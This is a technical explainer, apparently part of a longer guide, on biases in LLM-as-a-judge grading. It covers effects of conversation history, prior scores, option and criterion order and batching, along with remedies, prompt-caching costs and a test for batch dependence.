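A grade can be independent of the other answers and still be wrong. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared single-item grading with grading in a running conversation, using reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast graded 50 reports three ways: each in a fresh context, all in one conversation in alphabetical order by file name, and all in one conversation in reverse order. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

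They then took the reports to which teaching assistants had given a B or lower and checked how many of them Grok ranked near the bottom:

| How Grok graded the reports | Weak reports in Grok's bottom 20% | In its bottom 30% | In its bottom 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each report alone | 41.67% | 41.67% | 50.00% |
| Conversation, alphabetical order | 33.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| Conversation, reverse order | 25.00% | 33.33% | 50.00% |

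The differences in the first column are too small to show that grading each report alone agrees better with people. The percentages are consistent with a total of only 12 weak reports. With that total, Grok would have found five when it graded each report alone, and four and three in the two conversations. A random ranking would put two or three in the bottom fifth. In the last column, grading alone and the reverse-order conversation both found six.

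The study gives better evidence that the conversation changed the grades. Grok's grades in both conversations differed significantly from those it gave when grading each report alone. Students' relative standing also depended partly on the conversation history in the prompt. On a measure where 1 means the same relative standing, agreement was 0.53 between the two conversation orders, and 0.37 and 0.51 between those orders and grading alone. When Grok graded all 180 reports from the course separately, any two runs agreed at 0.67 or more, although these were single runs and not averages of three.

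Grading each of those 180 reports alone did not ensure accurate grades either. Grok put between 24% and 31% of the 29 weak reports in its bottom fifth, where chance would put 20%. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, put 24% to 28% there, but only 17% when the grades from its three runs were averaged. The human grades are an imperfect standard, since just one of five assistants marked each report and some low grades were for breaking rules such as the word limit. Even so, a teacher who relied on either model to find struggling students would have missed most of them.

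Xie and Alanwar compared the two formats on far more items. Their five smaller judges graded each comment and science answer alone and in fifteen random batches, and the researchers took the majority verdict from the batches. This majority differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of items, depending on the judge and task. Each verdict was a yes or a no, so when the two differed, exactly one matched the human label. On these items, the batch majority was right more often in four of the ten combinations of judge and task, and in one of those four it was right 83% of the time. In the other six, the single-item verdict was right at least as often.

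Grading an answer alone is therefore not a neutral baseline. Xie and Alanwar tested this further by adjusting the pass mark so that batch grading passed as many items as single-item grading. The single-item verdicts then differed from the batch majority on 10.4% of items. One batch differed from the majority of the other batches on 11.0%, so the single-item verdicts were about as typical as those from any one batch. Larger models might behave differently.

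A developer who grades each answer alone for the sake of fairness will also get frequent ties, and still has to compare a sample of the grades with human ones.

### An earlier score left in the prompt

Grading each answer in a fresh prompt removes the other answers, but the prompt can still contain an earlier verdict on the same answer. For example, a program may send an answer back for revision and attach the previous score to the new version.

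Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how such a score affected eight judges. GPT-5.2 wrote one competent but unexceptional answer for each of 20 tasks, and the judges scored these answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the criteria. In another, it also said that the answer was a revision and gave the attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it held no information about the answer. Every judge scored each version 100 times at each of four temperature settings.

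| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 (no clear effect) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (no clear effect) | −0.02 | +4.2 (no clear effect) |

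Cohen's d divides the change by the typical spread of the judge's scores. Llama-3.2-3B has the largest d because its scores varied little, even though its average fell by only a quarter of a point. The last column matters most to a developer who uses a pass mark. With Claude-4.5-Sonnet, a meaningless number in the prompt lowered the share of passes by 22 percentage points. The effect on Claude's scores varied a good deal by task, and with only 20 tasks, the average change could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.25 to −1.14.

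It is less clear whether the judges were anchoring, meaning that they moved their scores towards the earlier one. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also listed the attempt and the earlier score. GPT-4.1's probability of writing a 4 instead of a 5 was about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so it seems to have been reacting more to the fact that the text had failed before than to the score itself. On a summarising task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27, which is what anchoring would produce. All the earlier scores were failing ones, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would inflate the next.

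Category labels had a similar effect in a practical test. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 re-examine 441 messages that an older model had classified for a compliance system. Correct labels supplied by people showed that the older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did, so the visible label prevented about half of the corrections. For the other 219 messages, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without the wrong label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167.

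A warning to disregard the earlier verdict helped with the labels. Without the warning, the wrong label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the label. The warning did not help on a summarising task with numerical scores, where the average score fell by 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the fall to 0.63. Deleting the old score before sending the prompt is simpler, unless the judge needs it for the task.

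### The order of the scoring options

A judge that sees only one answer and no earlier scores still picks a grade from a list, often with a description of each grade. This is a multiple-choice question, and the order of the options can influence the choice.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this with six open-weight judges and a five-point scale. They listed the descriptions of the five scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each place exactly twice. Without position bias, a judge should therefore pick each place 20% of the time, even if it often gives a 4.

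On summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was almost even, at 20.3% and 21.1%. The direction of the bias depended on the model, as it does when judges compare two answers.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how many scores changed when they reversed or shuffled a list that normally ran from 1 to 5. Between 19% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores changed, depending on the set of answers. For Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the five judges, between 32% and 46% changed. Most of GPT-4o's changes were small, since its scores moved by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Even replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores.

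This bias does not make one answer's grade depend on another's, because the score options are listed in the same order for every answer. It can still change which answer wins. When an answer falls between a 3 and a 4, the order of the options may determine its grade, while a clear 5 stays a 5. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same task by their average score over ten orders, then by their average over ten repeats of the usual order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of tasks. Some of these differences may only be broken ties. The judges ran at temperature 0, so ten repeats in one order would give nearly the same whole number each time, while ten different orders can produce averages such as 3.8 and 4.1.

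A developer can reduce the bias by grading each answer with the options in several random orders and averaging the scores. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain in agreement with people that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of that gain. Telling the judge to ignore the order did almost nothing, but adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the measured bias by about a third.

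### Several criteria in one call

The halo effect in Thorndike's sense can also occur when each answer is graded alone, because many prompts ask for several scores for the same answer. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) describes an early case, in which GPT-4 read summaries of news articles and scored their coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 10 in one reply. A summary can be well organised and still get its facts wrong, and human experts' scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of only 0.315. GPT-4's scores for the two rose and fell almost together, with a correlation of 0.979.

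That comparison is between a model and people, so it can't show how much of the correlation came from putting the scores in one reply. Stureborg and colleagues ran a more direct second test, in which they moved coherence from first to last place among the four criteria and measured how well GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores for it agreed with the experts'. Agreement was 0.400 in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. This modest decline suggests that scores already in the reply interfered with later ones. In Sunkavalli's experiment with student essays, separate calls removed only about half of the common impression, presumably because the model reaches the same overall judgment of an essay in each call.

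The order of the criteria matters for newer judges too. When Xu and colleagues had their six judges score four or six criteria in one call, the scores changed significantly with the criterion's place in the list for 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst place averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest gap, for Qwen3.5-9B, was 0.80 points. Two developers who list the same criteria in different orders could therefore report noticeably different scores for the same text.

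Zhang and colleagues found that judges were usually less accurate when they checked all the criteria in one call. To see how the errors changed, they had three stronger models vote on whether each answer met each criterion. Checking everything together made Qwen2.5-3B, the smaller of the two judges, more lenient. It recognised more of the criteria that an answer met, but also accepted more that the answer failed. Its leniency increased more for criteria early and midway in the list than for those near the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. General leniency differs from a halo effect, which would help good answers and hurt poor ones, but both make a judge's verdicts on individual criteria less informative.

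Grading each criterion in a separate call is safer if a teacher wants to tell a student that an essay is well argued but badly organised. The case for separate calls is weaker when only the total score matters, because an error that spreads evenly over the criteria may not change the ranking of the essays.

### What separate prompts cost

Grading each answer in a separate prompt means paying to process the same instructions each time, but model providers now offer prompt caching, which avoids much of this expense. When many prompts begin with the same text, the provider stores the model's intermediate calculations for that text and charges less to reuse them.

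Xie and Alanwar give a formula for the input cost. Let S be the number of tokens that all the prompts share, L the number for each answer, k the number of answers in a batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Suppose the instructions and scale take up 2,000 tokens, each answer has 300, a batch holds 25 answers, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The input cost per answer, in tokens at the normal price, is then:

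| Format | Formula | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no cache | S + L | 2,000 + 300 = 2,300 |
| Alone, shared text cached | cS + L | 200 + 300 = 500 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | S/k + L | 80 + 300 = 380 |
| Batch of 25, shared text cached | cS/k + L | 8 + 300 = 308 |

Batching without a cache saves 83% of the input cost, in line with Pipal and colleagues' figure, but caching alone saves 78%. With caching, separate prompts still cost the equivalent of 120 more tokens per answer than uncached batches and 192 more than cached ones.

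The difference in cost is smaller still if the judge explains its grades. Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, so a 200-token explanation costs as much as 1,000 input tokens in either format. The total cost per answer is then equivalent to 1,500 input tokens for separate cached prompts and 1,380 for uncached batches, a difference of about 9%.

By the formulas, separate prompts are cheaper than uncached batches when c is less than 1/k, which is 0.04 for batches of 25. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cached tokens at a tenth of the normal input price for most of its models, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. At a fortieth, an answer graded alone costs 350 tokens, compared with 380 in an uncached batch. OpenAI charges a tenth for most models from GPT-5.6 onwards and a twentieth for some, including GPT-6.2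 Astra.

The formula leaves out the cost of storing the shared text, for which both companies charge at least 1.25 times the normal price. In the example, the first prompt would be billed as 2,800 tokens instead of 500, which adds only about two tokens per answer over 1,000 answers. But the stored text expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes after each use by default, while OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes on its newer models. A teacher who grades one essay an hour would pay the full price every time.

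Caching also depends on how the developer arranges the prompt. The shared text has to come first and be identical in every prompt, so a date or a student's name at the top would prevent any saving. The instructions, scale and reference answer should come before the student's answer. Prompts sent at the same time can't use the stored text until the first reply has begun, so with Anthropic's models the developer has to send one prompt, wait for the response to start and then send the rest.

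The shared text must also reach a minimum length. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models. Anthropic's ranges from 512 tokens for its newest models to 4,096 for some older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The 2,000 tokens in the example would be too short for Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic would charge full price for each prompt without reporting an error.

Batching keeps most of its price advantage when the instructions are short. With 300 shared tokens and no cache, grading an answer costs 600 tokens alone and 312 in a batch of 25. A developer can sometimes save money by adding useful examples until the shared text reaches OpenAI's 1,024-token minimum for caching. The cached text then costs about 102 tokens per prompt, so an answer graded alone costs about 402. OpenAI calculates that over ten prompts, this saves money if the shared text was originally at least 221 tokens long.

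Caching also makes it more practical to grade each criterion in a separate call. In the example with 2,000 shared tokens, four cached calls would cost the equivalent of about 2,000 tokens per answer, compared with 2,300 for one uncached call that grades all four criteria.

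## What helps when the answers must share a prompt?

A developer may need to put several answers in one prompt to compare them directly and break ties, or because the instructions are too short for caching to make separate prompts cheap. The remedies for position bias in a shared prompt range from having the judge reason before grading, which is not guaranteed to work, to changing the model so that the answers cannot influence one another.

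### Reasoning before the verdict

Many models can work through a problem in writing before they reply. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B with and without this reasoning on 1,000 items sampled from RewardBench. The model picked the same answer in both orders 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it, but reasoning took about 1.8 times as much computation.

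Consistency was 95.3% in both modes on ordinary chat questions, but it rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on reasoning tasks, where the judge can check an answer by working it out. Accuracy on the reasoning tasks also rose, from 77.1% to 96.1%, so the judge probably relied less on position because it could now tell which answer was right.

A short explanation written on request is a weaker remedy. It made the largest order effects worse for GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues found that it also increased order effects for Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, where the mean squared change after a swap was 0.193 with an explanation and 0.154 without one. Neither model has a trained reasoning mode. GPT-OSS-120b does, but it still reversed about a quarter of its verdicts on the *Guardian* summaries, although chance explained a good part of that, so a developer who turns reasoning on still has to swap the answers.

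### Swapping two answers

The usual precaution is to have the judge compare the two answers in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the number of comparisons and removes wins that came from an answer's position. It doesn't correct a judge that prefers the wrong answer in both orders, and with the judges of the *Guardian* summaries it would turn between a quarter and a half of the pairs into ties.

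Some of those ties contain usable information. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The verdicts conflict, but the average is 0.65, so A wins. A's position raises its probability in one order and lowers it in the other, so averaging roughly cancels the effect. With Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues got 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench by combining the two verdicts and 73.1% by averaging the probabilities before picking a winner, with ties counted as half right. GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted less often, and averaging raised its accuracy by a point or less. This method requires access to the judge's probabilities.

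Another idea is to let the judge answer "Equal", so that it doesn't have to choose by position when it sees little difference. Zarei and colleagues tried this on their summaries and counted a disagreement whenever swapping them changed the reply, including a change from a winner to "Equal". In another version, the judge wrote notes on both summaries and then compared them on each of four criteria, again with "Equal" allowed. The last column gives the share of these comparisons in which the same summary won in both orders.

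| Judge | Place of the article | Disagreement: forced choice | Disagreement: "Equal" allowed | Disagreement: notes, criteria and "Equal" | Consistent winner: notes, criteria and "Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Above | 53% | 70% | 18% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Below | 33% | 31% | 13% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Above | 28% | 38% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Below | 46% | 43% | 36% | 9% |
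| GPT-5-mini | Above | 27% | 39% | 18% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | Below | 49% | 57% | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Above | 25% | 39% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Below | 24% | 31% | 12% | 24% |

Adding the "Equal" option alone increased disagreement in six of the eight settings. With the article above, GPT-5-mini's outright reversals fell from 27% to 13%, but on another 26% of pairs it picked a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. DeepSeek answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its disagreement rose by 17 points because it chose the first slot even more often.

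The version with notes and criteria did better than a plain forced choice in seven of the eight settings. Zarei and colleagues report a reduction of 44% to 65%, but they measure it against a forced choice on each criterion without notes, which was usually less consistent than the plain forced choice.

Much of the improvement comes from comparisons that the judge rated as ties in both orders, which made up 51% to 67% of the total. A tie may be correct when two summaries are equally fluent, but there were no human ratings to confirm it. Median disagreement was 4% on fluency but 43% on informativeness, where summaries of equal length can differ most. A developer who needs a winner from most pairs would gain little from this version.

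### Repeating only the undecided pairs

Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, spend extra calls only on pairs where the two orders disagree:

1. Get a verdict in each order.
2. If one answer has more votes, stop and declare it the winner.
3. If the votes are level, get another verdict in each order and add them to the total.
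4. After 12 rounds, or 24 calls, declare a tie.

Suppose the first order produces A, A, A and the second produces B, B, A. The vote is tied after two rounds and A leads four to two after the third, so A wins after six calls.

Such an early lead usually lasts. For all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the judge and dataset, the judge gave the same verdict every time in at least one of the two orders, presumably the one that put its preferred answer in its preferred slot. If A wins every time in one order and even once in the other, B cannot overtake it.

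Across three unnamed models, the method averaged 3.3 to 9.4 calls for a pair of answers and 3.1 to 4.8 for a pair of search passages. It made 81% fewer calls than always making 24, with the same accuracy. The judge that needed 9.4 calls was consistent on only 24% to 68% of pairs, depending on the set of answers. When a judge always picks the same slot, whichever order the answers are in, the vote stays tied until the calls reach the limit. A second version, which uses the judge's stated confidence to stop sooner on such pairs, made 87% fewer calls but was slightly less accurate.

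Repeating a prompt helps only if the output varies a little, so it requires some random sampling. A fixed correction, such as a handicap for the first slot, would take less computation but would often be useless, because a judge can favour different slots on different pairs. On one dataset, a judge favoured the first slot on 30% of pairs and the second on 33%.

### Voting over several orders of one batch

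For longer lists, the equivalent of a swap is to grade the same batch in several random orders and take each item's most common grade. Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024), in *BatchPrompt*, tested this on 320 unrelated yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. GPT-4 answered 90.6% correctly when it saw them one at a time. In batches, it scored as follows:

| Orders in the vote | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 |
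|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 90.6% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 90.9% | 86.3% |

GPT-3.5, a weaker model, gained more from voting. In batches of 32, its score rose from 70.0% with one order to 77.8% with nine, still well below the 86.8% it scored when given one question at a time.

A single round used about a fifth as many tokens as separate prompts, but nine rounds could use more than separate prompts. To save tokens, Lin and colleagues had the model mark each label as confident or not, and dropped an item once it received the same confident label twice in a row. About 80% of items needed only two rounds. With batches of 32 and at most five rounds, GPT-4 scored 90.9% using 27% of the input tokens.

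That comparison predates cheap caching. In the earlier example with 2,000 tokens of instructions, an answer cost 500 tokens when graded alone with a cache and at least 308 in a batch. Two rounds of batch grading would therefore cost at least 616 tokens per answer, more than grading each answer alone, so voting doesn't make sense for a developer who batches only to save money.

Accuracy can also recover while individual grades still depend on which items are graded together. Xie and Alanwar split their items into batches in two random ways, graded each split in nine orders, and compared the majority verdicts. Voting over three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips, meaning verdicts that differed between the two splits. Five orders left 60% to 69%, and nine left 52% to 60%. Nine times as many grading runs would bring a flip rate of 15% down to about 8%.

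Reshuffling gives an answer a new slot and puts its neighbours in a new order, but they are the same 24 neighbours. If they lower its score on average, they do so in every round. For an average over m orders, the variance that the context contributes is:

remaining variance = membership + (everything else) / m

In these runs, group membership accounted for about 17% of the variance. Averaging the scores over nine orders leaves 0.17 + 0.83/9, or 26%, of the variance. Flips grow with the square root of the variance, and √0.26 is 0.51, so about half of them would remain. A majority vote does slightly worse because it ignores how far each score was from the pass mark. Under Xie and Alanwar's model, 4.5% to 8.9% of items would still get different decisions in two random partitions, even with unlimited orders.

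This limit does not matter when a developer is picking the best answer from a fixed set that fits in one prompt, because no answers are added or removed.

### Balanced orders

Random shuffles can be unlucky. Over a handful of batches, one answer may come first three times and another never. A Williams square, a design from classical experiments, prevents this. For four answers it takes four batches:

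| Batch | 1st slot | 2nd slot | 3rd slot | 4th slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each answer appears in each slot once and directly after every other answer once. For example, B follows A in the first batch, opens the second, and follows D in the third and C in the fourth. Such a square exists for any even number of answers and needs as many batches as there are answers. A developer with a larger budget can use several squares, randomly assigning the answers to the letters for each one.

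Li and Ding simulated the search for the best of six items, using the sequence effects they had estimated for two real judges. The table shows how often the item with the highest acceptance rate was the best one:

| Batches | Claude Haiku 4.5, random orders | Claude Haiku 4.5, Williams square | Gemini 2.5 Flash, random orders | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
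| 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% | 49.8% | 49.3% |

(The best item's lead shrank as the number of batches grew, so accuracy hardly rises down the columns.)

The square added one to three points with Claude's estimates and nothing measurable with Gemini's, because only Claude treated the first item very differently from the rest. The gain shrinks in larger sets, where each item is seldom first. The square uses no extra tokens, so there is little reason not to use it for a small set, but it only removes bad luck in the ordering. It does not correct the distortion when a developer compares the acceptance rates of two groups of unequal variety.

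### Correcting for the sequence with a statistical model

A developer can instead estimate the sequence effects and subtract them. To do this, they collect many shuffled batches, fit the log-odds model that Li and Ding used to measure contrast, and compare the items' quality terms rather than their acceptance rates.

With Claude's estimates and ordinary random orders, this picked the best of six items about three percentage points more often than acceptance rates did, and adding a Williams square didn't consistently improve it further. With Gemini's estimates, it made no difference.

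The correction matters more for comparing groups. In the simulation where two groups had equal average quality but unequal variety, comparing acceptance rates produced false positives in up to 55% of runs. The standard test based on the fitted model produced them in 3.8% to 5.5% of runs.

The model needs a lot of data, especially if it is slightly wrong. When the simulated judge's verdicts depended on its previous three but the fitted model accounted for only one, the false positive rate was 24.5% with 30 batches and 6.0% with 90. The simulated judges also followed the same kind of formula as the model, but a real judge does so only approximately. A developer should therefore check the fitted model against new batches, as Li and Ding did. Even a well-fitted model adjusts only for slots and earlier verdicts, not for which other items are in the prompt.

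### Voting over different batches

To also average out the effect of which answers share a prompt, a developer has to group each answer with different ones in every round. Each answer's average grade then becomes more stable, but it settles on the answer's typical grade in a batch, which may differ from the grade it would get alone.

Suppose an answer passes when the judge sees it alone but passes in only 30% of random batches. The verdict from a single batch matches the single-item verdict 30% of the time, but the majority verdict from fifteen batches matches it only about 5% of the time, and adding more batches pushes that rate closer to zero.

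This happened to many of the items that Xie and Alanwar graded. Grades from one random batch differed from single-item grades on 10.9% to 19.8% of items, and voting over fifteen batches removed only about a fifth of that disagreement. Repeated mixing makes the most sense for someone who wants a shared scale, as in BatchEval, and the least for someone who wants to reproduce single-item grades cheaply.

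### Hiding the answers from one another

A developer who runs an open-weight model can change how it processes the prompt. An attention mask can let each answer's tokens attend only to the shared instructions and to that same answer. The developer also starts every answer at the same position number, as if each came directly after the instructions.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) makes these two changes to a model without further training, but predicts some loss of quality because the model has less information to work with and the format differs slightly from what it was trained on. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) therefore trains the model on prompts in this form.

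In this design, the model can still use all the answers when it writes the text that follows them, so which answers share the prompt can still affect the output.

In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) go further and score each item using only the shared text and that item. Their models ranked 25 films or books by how well they suited a user. The table compares these models with ones that had the same training but no mask. Agreement between rankings from different orders is 1 when the rankings are identical.

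| Model and items | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, isolated | NDCG@10, ordinary | NDCG@10, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 0.886 | 0.988 | 0.849 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 0.776 | 0.983 | 0.411 | 0.387 |
| Mistral 7B, films | 0.877 | 0.994 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.741 | 0.985 | 0.462 | 0.417 |

Isolation made the rankings almost independent of order but lowered their quality by 2% to 10%, perhaps because the models could no longer compare the items. Most of the gain in consistency came from the mask. For Llama on films, agreement was 0.919 with the mask alone and 0.539 with the shared position numbers alone. These models recommend products, so a judge could lose more or less quality.

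For batch grading, the mask would also have to hide the grades the judge has already written. Xie and Alanwar add that neither the position numbers nor the labels may depend on the slot, since a label such as "c12" reveals it. A judge built this way is effectively doing single-item grading in one pass, so it cannot help compare rival answers. It may not save much computation either. Someone who runs their own model can reuse cached instructions of any length with almost no extra computation, and separate prompts then give the same independence without changing the model.

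### A test for any batched judge

A developer can find out how much a batched judge depends on its batches without any human labels:

1. Take several hundred answers of the kind the judge will grade, and grade them in random batches of the planned size.
2. Mix all the answers into new random batches and grade them again.
3. Send the first batches again with renamed labels or a slightly reworded instruction.
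4. Grade a sample of the answers alone.

The developer then counts how many decisions differ between the first run and each of the others. Suppose that out of 400 decisions, 48 change in the new batches and 18 change after the rewording. The flip rates are 12% and 4.5%, so the new batches change 7.5 percentage points more of the decisions than a harmless edit does. A measured 12% could reflect a true rate of roughly 9% to 15% with 400 answers, or about 6% to 18% with 100. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because answers in the same batch influence one another's grades.

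Grading a sample of answers one at a time can reveal a shift that new batches miss. On star ratings, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of decisions, but Xie and Alanwar estimate that the typical batch verdict differed from the single-item verdict on 3.8% to 5.2% of reviews. For most of the judges, that difference was larger than the change from new batches. To learn which format is right, the developer needs human grades only for the answers on which the two differ. The single-item prompt also needs a rewording check, because rewording it changed the measured disagreement by up to 4.5 points for an individual judge and task.

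Rival answers to one question need a slightly different test. The developer keeps each set together, changes only the order, and counts how often the winner changes. Sending the same prompt twice shows how often the winner changes by chance, and the developer compares the two rates.
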